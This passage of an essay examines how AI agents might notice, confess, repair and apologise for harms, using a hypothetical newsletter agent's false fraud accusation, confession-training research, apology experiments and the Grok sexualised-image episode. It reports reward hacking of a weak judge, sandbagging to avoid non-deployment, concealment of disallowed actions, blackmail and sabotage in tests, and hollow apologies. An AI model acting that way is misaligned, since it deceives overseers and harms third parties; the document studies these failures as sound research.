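The newsletter's software can log who received the accusation against Ruth Amsel and who received the correction. But the agent still has to realise that the accusation was false, tell somebody and act on it. Handling a case like this takes five skills, which developers could train separately. The evidence is much better for some than for others:

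| Skill | What the newsletter's agent would have to do | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | Realise that the court record concerns someone else | Very little; trained models still miss mistakes they don't recognise |
| Admitting it | Tell the operator what it posted and why it was wrong | Good, in tests where the model broke its instructions |
| Choosing a repair | Prefer a public retraction to silent deletion | Researchers have trained a reward model to pick between plans, but not the agent that writes them |
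| Carrying it out | Correct the post and notify each recipient once | Tests of recovery by models without special training |
| Not repeating it | Check identities before it next names someone | A simulated robot managed it in some set-ups |

No published study appears to have trained an agent in all five skills, from noticing a public harm to not repeating it. Most training work focuses on admission.

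### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model from 2025. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and training scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from whoever runs the model and not from its user, asks for a confession.
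3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It says whether it followed each one, gives its evidence, and lists anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession. The score for the original answer stays the same, whatever the model admits.

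*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and still keep the proceeds of the offence.

Their argument that this should produce honesty holds even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with code that merely passes the tests. Training then favours the trick. Now suppose the judge of confessions is just as easy to fool and accepts a false denial half the time. An honest confession still earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is likely because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

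OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. The judge increasingly accepted these answers. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's failures.

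This is good evidence because nobody had told the model to cheat. But a judge can check a confessed word count by counting the words in one sentence, while to check a confession about Amsel it would need the court record and enough information to tell two people apart.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%. A false negative is a case where the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. The figure is an average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

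As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it also isn't the share of violations that the model failed to confess. That share would be 8.8% if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it wasn't sure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. The change could be greater honesty, but the model may just have learned to write more thorough and definite reports. It isn't clear that the tests, which tempted the model to misbehave in its answers, also gave it any reason to lie in its confessions.

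Results got worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. An operator would learn from such a confession what happened but not why. People harmed by medical errors, for example, want to know both.

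*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The researchers then gave the models a hidden harmful objective alongside an ordinary task, told them to avoid detection, and questioned them. They measured how well the answers revealed hidden objectives with an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect detection. The trained models scored 0.98 and the original model scored 0. The trained models revealed between 28% and 100% of the details.

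This result is impressive because admitting a factual error is very different from admitting sabotage. But these models were explicitly instructed to pursue the hidden objective, so they had the information they needed to disclose it.

### Mistakes the agent doesn't know about

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deception, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore less help in a case like Amsel's, where the agent that accused her believed it had read the record correctly. Asked for a confession, it would probably list "post accurate warnings about dishonest traders" and report that it had complied.

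A confession also follows a checklist of instructions, and some harms to strangers don't break any of them. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions that developers thought to ask. The instructions behind the false police tip didn't forbid sending forms, so a confession would have revealed the tip only if the model had treated honesty towards the police as an unstated instruction.

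More specific questions might help. Claude Opus 4.7 conceded that it lacked permission only after Anthropic asked a second, narrower question. After every post that names someone, a newsletter could ask its agent which details in the record match that person. The agent might then notice a mismatch, although this would be closer to a second fact-check than to a confession.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, monitoring software was worse at finding problems from confessions than from this reasoning, although some of the tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias rather than wrongdoing. However, confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

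That advantage is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misconduct of Claude and other AI systems. Such concealment is a much harder test for confessions than mistakes like miscounting words.

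The model writes a confession on request, and even a perfect one goes only to whoever requested it. The newsletter would have to ask for one after each task, read it and tell Amsel.

### When hiding a harm pays

A simple calculation shows why OpenAI kept the two rewards apart. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a developer deducts 10 points whenever it catches an agent hiding a harm, and it catches 30% of hidden harms. Hiding then costs the agent 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average. If training teaches the agent to maximise its score, it will admit a harm only when admission costs less than 3. The general condition is:

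penalty for admitted harm < chance of detection × penalty for hidden harm

So the developer might set the penalty for an admitted harm at 2 points. The agent now admits its harms, but it also has less reason to avoid them. Suppose that skipping an identity check saves the agent effort worth 2.5 points and leads to a false accusation. Skipping the check wasn't worthwhile when the penalty was 3 points, but it is now that the penalty is 2.

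The loss of deterrence is fairly small, because a penalty of 10 that the agent usually escapes never deterred it as much as a certain penalty of 10 would. Better detection helps with both problems. If the developer caught 80% of hidden harms, the expected penalty for hiding one would be 8 points. The developer could then set the penalty for an admitted harm at 7, and the agent would still do better by admitting it.

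Rewarding repair could also train agents to cause harm in order to repair it. Suppose an agent loses 2 points for a harm it admits and earns 5 for a successful repair. An agent that posts a false accusation, admits it and retracts it gains 3 points, while an agent that never accuses anyone falsely gains nothing.

The bonus therefore has to be smaller than the penalty. With a bonus of 1, the scores come out in the right order:

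| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causes no harm | 0 |
| Causes harm, admits it and repairs it | −1 |
| Causes harm and admits it, but doesn't repair it | −2 |
| Causes harm and hides it | −3 |

Even here, a harmful shortcut raises the agent's total score if it gains the agent more than 1 point on its task. The bonus also works only if the developer can tell a good repair from one that merely looks good. If the developer checks only whether the post is still online, the agent will learn to delete posts silently.

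### What a separate reward solves

Suppose instead that an honest confession earns a separate reward of up to 4 points. An agent that gained 2.5 points from its shortcut keeps them when it confesses. If the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, confessing earns 3.6 points on average and denying earns 2. The agent does better by confessing, and the developer hasn't had to reduce the penalty for harm detected in other ways.

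This allows disclosure without weakening deterrence, but it doesn't strengthen deterrence either, because the shortcut still earns the same reward. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The separation may also be hard to maintain. OpenAI wants to use confessions to find problems during training, and a developer that finds a problem will normally try to fix it. If the fix penalises the behaviour that a model has confessed to, confessing still leads to a penalty, but a later one. It is not known whether models would learn this connection, and it probably depends on how directly a developer uses individual confessions.

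Another weakness in the argument that honesty is easier than lying is that denials are harder to check than admissions. A judge can verify an admission by looking at the one fault the model describes, but it has to check the whole task to verify a claim that nothing went wrong. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that a judge could have found with a little help, and weaker for harms that only an expert or the victim would recognise.

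A confession reward also gives an agent no incentive to repair harm. An agent trained this way could give the newsletter an excellent account of the false accusation and still leave the accusation online. If the developer adds a reward for retracting it, the agent can again earn reward by causing harm and then retracting it.

### A robot that apologises and changes its behaviour

Harland and colleagues came closest to linking several of the skills in 2023, a year before their review of AI apology. Their method, Act-Assess-Apologise, adds two stages to an agent's cycle of actions. After each action, the agent checks whether the user is upset and whether its recent actions could be the cause. If so, it acknowledges the harm, explains what caused it and changes its priorities.

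The test used a simulated robot in a living room drawn as a grid. The robot had to collect some rubbish and return home without leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. It earned 50 points for finishing, and lost 1 for each step and 50 for disturbing the table or the cat. In both room layouts, the robot couldn't collect the rubbish without disturbing the table or the cat.

The robot first practised for 4,000 rounds and learned several routes. Each of its goals had a minimum score, which the robot tried to reach before it pursued anything else. A minimum of −50 effectively switched off the goal concerning the cat, because even running over the cat's tail satisfied it. When the robot apologised about the cat, it raised this minimum to 0 and chose a route that avoided the cat if it knew one. At this stage, it only switched between routes it had already learned.

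Simulated users cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. When the user cared only about the cat, the method worked very well in one layout. In six of the eight starting configurations, the robot ran over the cat every time before apologising and never afterwards, when it displaced the table instead, which this user didn't mind.

In the same layout, a user who cared about both got an apology in all 800 rounds. The robot correctly identified what had upset the user 99% of the time, but it had no route that spared both, so it kept running over the cat. Its script included an admission that it couldn't improve further. In the other layout, the robot often protected the table by leaving the rubbish uncollected. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to abandon its task when the harm would be serious.

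Even in this tiny world, the robot sometimes failed to identify what it had done wrong. In the second layout, with the user who cared only about the cat, the accuracy of its apologies ranged from 8% to 29% in the configurations where it apologised at all. Harland and colleagues suggest that this was because the table and the cat were too close together. Yet the robot could read the user's mood perfectly, and only its own actions ever upset the user. A newsletter's agent, by contrast, would get angry messages from guilty traders as well as innocent bookkeepers, and might never hear from Amsel.

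The method doesn't train the robot to repair harm in the usual sense. The robot could sometimes push the table back, but as part of its ordinary task, not the apology. Harland and colleagues limited it to one apology per round because apologising "does not remove the offensive state". In a later review of studies from 2020 to 2023, they found little technical work on systems that can apologise.

### Can an agent keep a promise to improve?

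The robot's promise was binding because the program that produced the apology also changed the priorities that controlled its route. A language model that writes "I will check identities in future" has only produced text, which it may lose when the task ends. The apologies in *From Apology to Action* were not binding either.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour, which such a promise requires. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether they gave in to pressure or misused a tool, and then asked the models to predict the results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it about "capable AI agents in general" did just as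 well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI systems in general rather than themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were trying to predict. A newsletter would be wiser to rely on a software rule that blocks any post naming a person until someone has checked the person's identity.

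### Does the training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train an agent on every harm it might cause, so developers need its training to generalise. For example, an agent that has practised on misdirected payments also needs to respond sensibly after making a false accusation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem for a different kind of behaviour. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the assistant resisted, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

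A much smaller set of different examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. This set had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of temptations, and the model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

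Training on situations close to the test didn't improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way.

This suggests that a large collection of sample apologies would be a poor place to start when training agents to repair harm. An agent might learn to apologise after the kinds of accident in the collection and do nothing after others. Examples that explain why a stranger needs a correction, and why silent deletion doesn't provide one, would probably work better. This is an extrapolation, since Kutasov and colleagues measured whether models chose to do harm, not what they did afterwards.

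Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic says it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Opus 4.7, which attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests that the agents could optimise for.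 Existing tests of recovery mostly cover damage on a computer or in a customer's account, not damage to a stranger's reputation.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical alignment training could give two models different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The same examples of apology could therefore teach one model to repair harm and another to placate whoever complains. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* that deleted its records and agreed to leave the server behaved much like the second model.

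How long such lessons last is also uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of reading about Claude's constitution survived further training, but the further training was also aimed at preventing harm. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier studies hadn't examined whether similar benefits survive the training that makes leading models better at reasoning, or extend to realistic work by agents.

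A developer could test this directly for repair by training an agent on accidents with bookings, payments and files, then letting it publish a false accusation in a simulated newsletter. The test would measure whether the agent noticed the error without help, told the operator, sent one correction to every reader and checked the next name it posted. The developer would have to keep false accusations out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

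## Is an agent's apology sincere or only a performance?

Suppose the newsletter's agent has repaired what it can for Ruth Amsel by retracting its accusation of fraud, telling every subscriber and taking her name off the blocklist. It then emails her to say it is deeply sorry for the pain it caused. Amsel might find this comforting, or she might wonder whether anyone is actually sorry.

### What an apology requires

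In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology a categorical apology. The offender admits the facts, accepts blame, regrets the act without conditions, and commits to reform and redress. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises Smith's account as twelve features. Smith treats these as an ideal, so an apology may lack several of them and still count. The paper contrasts the categorical apology with the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message to callers on hold.

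The table groups the twelve features and gives a rough view of who could supply them in Amsel's case.

| What a categorical apology needs | The agent | The newsletter's editor |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, and the particular harm done | Yes, if its log is accurate | Yes, using the agent's log |
| Acceptance of blame by someone responsible | It can write the words, but may not have the standing | Yes, for the newsletter's part |
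| A moral principle that both sides share | It can name one, but may not hold it | Yes |
| Respect for the victim as a moral agent | In its wording | Yes |
| Delivery to the victim | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditional regret, sincere intentions and fitting emotions | Philosophers disagree | Yes, though people can fake them |
| Reform and redress | Only within its tools and permissions | Yes, including payment and new rules |

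The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action when the right person says them. An umpire can put a player out by calling "out", but a spectator can't. Austin counted "I apologise" among these sentences. So an apology needs suitable words and a speaker with the standing to say them, and the dispute about AI is mostly over whether an AI system can have that standing.

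### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology can't be sincere, partly because an apology expresses an attitude to one's own conduct. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I", and repeating people's words doesn't give it their attitudes. Someone who hears "I am angry" learns that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves. So a chatbot might have beliefs about the world and still lack the beliefs about itself that an apology requires.

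The rest of the argument is moral. Someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as able to answer for their actions and commit to doing better. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, can't make plans, and often lose all record of a conversation when the user closes the window. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justified or not. A person who apologised this way might be polite, but their apologies would mean nothing.

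Some philosophers suggest that people can treat a chatbot's statements as make-believe assertions. This can be useful, just as pretending that there is a hunter called Orion in the sky helps people find real stars. Magnus and colleagues think this doesn't work for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry only adds to the fiction about the chatbot, and the user learns nothing about the world from it.

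The subtitle *Beyond bullshit* refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made with no concern for whether they are true. The term doesn't quite fit apologies, because they aren't true or false. *Beyond bullshit* suggests that it could also cover apologies made with no concern for who wronged whom.

Parts of this argument are out of date. Magnus and colleagues quote chatbots from 2023 and 2024, whereas an agent in 2026 may keep a log of its actions, work on a plan for hours and write itself a rule against repeating a mistake. These abilities weaken the objection that the offender can't remember the offence or plan to avoid another, though none of them is remorse. It is also unsettled whether chatbots have beliefs. Magnus and colleagues cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think it likely that advanced chatbots have states at least somewhat like beliefs.

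The point about make-believe is weaker when an agent has acted in the world. If the agent tells Amsel that it matched her surname and ignored the address in the court record, she learns something true and useful. Harland and colleagues list this informative function of an apology alongside comforting the victim and upholding shared standards. It is a reason to include the explanation, but a plain correction would give Amsel the same facts, so it does little to justify expressing regret. Magnus and colleagues accept that future chatbots' apologies could be informative, for example if the remorse they expressed matched the gravity of the harm, or if they credibly signalled that the error would not recur.

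No scholar seems to have defended the view that chatbots can apologise authentically. The closest thing to a defence may be the philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which Schafer (2023) discussed in a lecture. Danaher holds that if a robot behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should grant it the same status. By extension, an agent that consistently behaved like a remorseful person would deserve the same credit as that person.

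Courts already have to judge human remorse from outward signs. Schafer quotes a 2002 Rhode Island decision in which the court agreed with a trial judge who had "detected no salt in the offender's tears". But the judge at least knew that people can feel remorse. A language model trained on human apologies would write like a remorseful person whether or not it felt anything, so its wording is poor evidence of remorse. A behaviourist would have to look at what the model did over time.

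### Should the operator or developer apologise instead?

Another view is that only the people behind an AI system can apologise for it. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, argues this about Grok, a chatbot that produced sexualised images of real people. On this view, the company has to answer for the harm because it built the product and set its limits. Reports that the chatbot apologised let the company's executives avoid apologising themselves.

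This view is convincing about blame and redress. Smith's ideal requires the person who apologises to be responsible for the wrong, and a company can pay compensation, change its product and face consequences if it breaks a promise. But one apology may not cover everyone's part in the harm. Amsel's editor can apologise for letting an agent name people without anyone checking, while only the developer can apologise for faults in the model's training.

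The people responsible may also know little about the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator hadn't read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before the agent published it. An agent with a good log can supply the facts people need to apologise. Confession training might make those facts more reliable, though it would not produce regret.

It would be sensible for the editor to write to Amsel in the editor's own name and include the agent's account of how it confused her with someone else. That account doesn't need to express sorrow. A court might treat the letter as evidence, but that is a separate question.

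### What agents do after they apologise

Researchers can observe what an agent does after it apologises, but they cannot observe its remorse directly. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Each player therefore gets fewer penalty points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get fewer if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

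Each trial had four steps:

1. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. The copies hadn't actually played it.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise. If it did, it wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason for its decision, such as remorse or repairing trust.
3. Each copy saw what the other had decided.
4. Each copy chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round.

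The study produced 8,640 records from four models, using three versions of the penalties. For 7,680 of them, the researchers also told the copies about one earlier round, including who had apologised after it. The last 480 records come from a separate experiment with compensation.

The table shows how often each side cooperated after an apology in the main experiment.

| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after both defected | Its partner |
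|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

Claude's apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate. After defecting alone, it cooperated in 73% of trials when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for their own defection, but they apologised so consistently that there are almost no trials without an apology for comparison. Their partners often defected despite the apologies. Gemini's partner did so more than half the time, even though Gemini itself had almost always gone back to cooperating.

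Mistral's apologies, if anything, predicted less cooperation. After both players had defected, it cooperated in 94% of trials without an apology and 49% with one. It also apologised when it had been wronged, and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In all 30 trials where a wronged Mistral had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then both defected.

The reasons the models chose didn't predict much either. When Claude had defected alone and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both players cooperated in about 74% of the next rounds, compared with about 23% when Mistral chose the same reason in the same situation.

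Some broken promises may have been mistakes. In the game, "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" meant cooperation, but Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A. An agent that confuses the two options isn't necessarily insincere, though its partner suffers either way. It also can't reform if it misunderstands what it did wrong.

Claude's apologies were associated with its cooperation, but the results don't establish that apologising caused it to cooperate. Claude was more likely to apologise for defecting alone when both players had apologised after the earlier round (70%) than when only Claude had (23%). A friendlier history could therefore have made it both more apologetic and more cooperative. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar when the models knew nothing about earlier rounds. To test for a causal effect, researchers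 could randomly assign which agents apologise.

The game also differs greatly from Amsel's situation. The players were copies of one model, nobody lost anything real, and each trial ended after one further move. Unlike a player, Amsel can't punish the agent in the next round. But the finding that two models can write similar apologies and then behave very differently still applies.

### Does paying make an apology more credible?

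Talk is cheap, so economists often look for signals that cost something. *From Apology to Action* cites a 2009 study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe, which found that people see costlier apologies as more sincere. In the compensation experiment, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. These are the results after an agent had defected alone, with 30 trials for each model:

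| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment, in points | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

Mistral was the agent most willing to pay, but it was also one of the less reliable partners. It paid every time and still defected in 12 of the 30 trials. With Claude, both players cooperated less often after a paid apology (3 of 14) than after an unpaid one (9 of 16). These numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that an agent that pays is more likely to reform.

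Paying may have influenced Gemini's partner more than it revealed about Gemini. Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, whether or not it had paid. Its partner defected after 18 of the 22 unpaid apologies and none of the eight paid ones. Gemini chose when to pay, so something else could explain this large difference.

The payments weren't a real sacrifice. The agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next move, but those points affected nothing afterwards. The same problem would arise if the newsletter's agent offered Amsel $500 of the newsletter's money. She would have the $500, but the offer would be little evidence of how the agent will behave.

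### Grok's apology and its refusal to apologise

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it answers users and posts images they request. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in real photographs. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces two statements Grok then made about a sexualised image of two young girls.

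When one user asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened, it wrote that it deeply regretted the image, called it a failure in safeguards and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. In response to another request, for "a defiant non-apology", Grok dismissed the complaints, wrote "It's just pixels" and told people to deal with it.

Reports differ on the date of the apology. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* places it on a Wednesday, which was 31 December. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* gives 28 December but embeds the post, dated 1 January 2026. The image dates from the 28th, and time zones could explain the gap between the other two dates. Techdirt gives no date for the defiant reply, but Grok had posted it by 7 January, when the article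 appeared.

It isn't surprising that Grok wrote both texts, since the two users asked for opposite things. A human speechwriter could have done the same. But nobody would take a speechwriter's draft as the speechwriter's own apology, whereas several news outlets took Grok's text as an admission by Grok or its owner. A stronger test would be to ask neutral questions in many separate conversations and count how often the answers agreed. The two posts are still enough to show that this apology didn't commit Grok to anything.

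Grok also made claims on its developer's behalf. The broadcaster DW quotes it as writing, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, xAI answered Reuters' questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", which did not mention a fix. NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) reports that Musk called efforts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship".

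Grok's conduct also did not improve after the apology. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. Musk had drawn attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini, so the surge had an obvious cause other than the apology.

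The apology dealt with one image of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced from 29 December to 8 January. From this, it estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images in that period.

The company made the changes. On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company announced technical measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, governments in several countries had opened investigations. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits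 didn't apply to Grok's app or website. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok produced intimate images of a reporter from The Verge at his request.

Grok could describe the harm done by its sexualised images in an apology when someone asked for one. But in tests by Reuters, it continued to make such images after being told that the person in them had seen the pictures and was crying.

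### How people receive an apology from an AI

People respond to these apologies even when they think the apologies are empty. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. The mistakes were a career suggestion based on gender stereotypes, an invented academic reference and a wrong booking time. The team included the three philosophers who wrote *Chatbot apologies*.

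Participants compared three kinds of apology, two at a time. A rote apology consisted only of "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user. Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and for a booking error. They preferred empathic ones for a stereotype, where the explanatory apology attributed the mistake to biases in the training data and some participants considered this an excuse. Rote apologies ranked last for every mistake, but none of the differences was statistically significant for an invented reference.

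In about two-thirds of comments on whether chatbots are like people, participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. Yet those who thought chatbots had less agency were somewhat more likely to choose the empathic apology. This fits Magnus and colleagues' warning that an apology can affect people during a conversation even if they dismiss it as empty when they think about it.

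Kim and Song (2021), in an older experiment that measured trust directly, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, had 193 people play a five-round investment game with advice from an AI agent. The agent, either human-like or machine-like, earned their trust, let them down, then apologised, blaming either itself or outside circumstances. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, the human-like agent recovered more trust by blaming itself, and the machine-like agent by blaming circumstances. That is a little worrying, because an agent's appearance doesn't show whose fault the bad advice was.

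Other results are mixed. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, people rated agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a robot's broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler repair that promised nothing.

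These experiments mostly survey the system's users, so they provide little evidence about a stranger like Amsel, who never chose to deal with the agent. They also usually measure people's opinions of the system rather than whether they keep relying on it, which matters more. Some researchers now study reliance, including Turel and Cui (2026), who compared AI and human apologies after errors.

### When restored trust does harm

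An apology that wins back trust without any reform can itself do harm, because people start relying again on a system that is as unreliable as before. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust leads people to depend on a system inappropriately and puts them at risk, while too little stops them from using a system that could help.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that after the false accusation against Amsel, 60% of the newsletter's 10,000 readers start checking its warnings before believing them. The agent then publishes an apology that readers find moving, and the share who check falls to 20%. If its next accusation is also false, it misleads 8,000 readers instead of 4,000, so the apology has doubled the damage to the next victim.

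The newsletter could publish an apology that makes readers more careful by saying that the agent confuses people with similar names, that nobody has fixed this yet and that readers should check any warning about a named person. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation reduced the chatbot's credibility. Ashktorab and colleagues list this as a weakness, but if a system is unreliable, an explanation that makes people trust it less helps them.

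An agent's apology can also draw attention away from the people who could prevent a repeat. Readers of a headline saying that Grok had apologised could easily have assumed that xAI had accepted fault. An operator could exploit this by letting its agent keep apologising, without changing anything or compensating anyone itself. The victim may then look unreasonable for continuing to complain.

Some hollow apologies are harmless. A brief "sorry" after an agent gets a booking time wrong is ordinary politeness, and nobody is likely to rely on it. A hollow apology is more dangerous when the stakes are higher and when it implies more about the agent's future conduct.

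### Tests that need no view about inner states

Amsel, the newsletter or an outside researcher can check whether the apology is specific and stable, whether the agent gave anything up by making it, and whether the agent's conduct changed afterwards. Amsel doesn't have to settle whether the agent feels anything.

A specific apology says which statement was false, how the mistake happened, who was harmed and what is still unrepaired. An apology that would suit another victim with only the name changed is close to a rote one. An agent should also apologise only when it has done something wrong, which researchers can test by sending it a mixture of justified and unjustified complaints. *From Apology to Action* subtracts an agent's apology rate when it was wronged from its rate when it was at fault. In the trials with information about an earlier round, the difference was 97 percentage points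 for Gemini, 95 for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude and −11 for Mistral.

Sacrifice is harder to interpret as a sign of sincerity. An editor who pays Amsel and puts the retraction at the top of the newsletter has given something up. An agent has no money or reputation of its own in the usual sense, but it could lose something that affects its work, such as permission to name people without approval. Even a large sacrifice may only show that the agent gives in easily, as the agent in *Agents of Chaos* did under pressure. Mistral's payments are another reason to give sacrifice less weight than the other tests.

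To test stability, the newsletter could give the same log to 20 fresh copies of the agent and ask each what happened. Some questions should be neutral and others hostile, such as one from an editor hinting that Amsel is lying. The newsletter would count how many answers gave the same facts and accepted the same responsibility. Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have struggled, since it often took back its admissions of possible harm. A good agent should still change its account if new evidence shows it was wrong. A developer could also train an agent to repeat one apology under any pressure, so a stable apology is only a minimum requirement.

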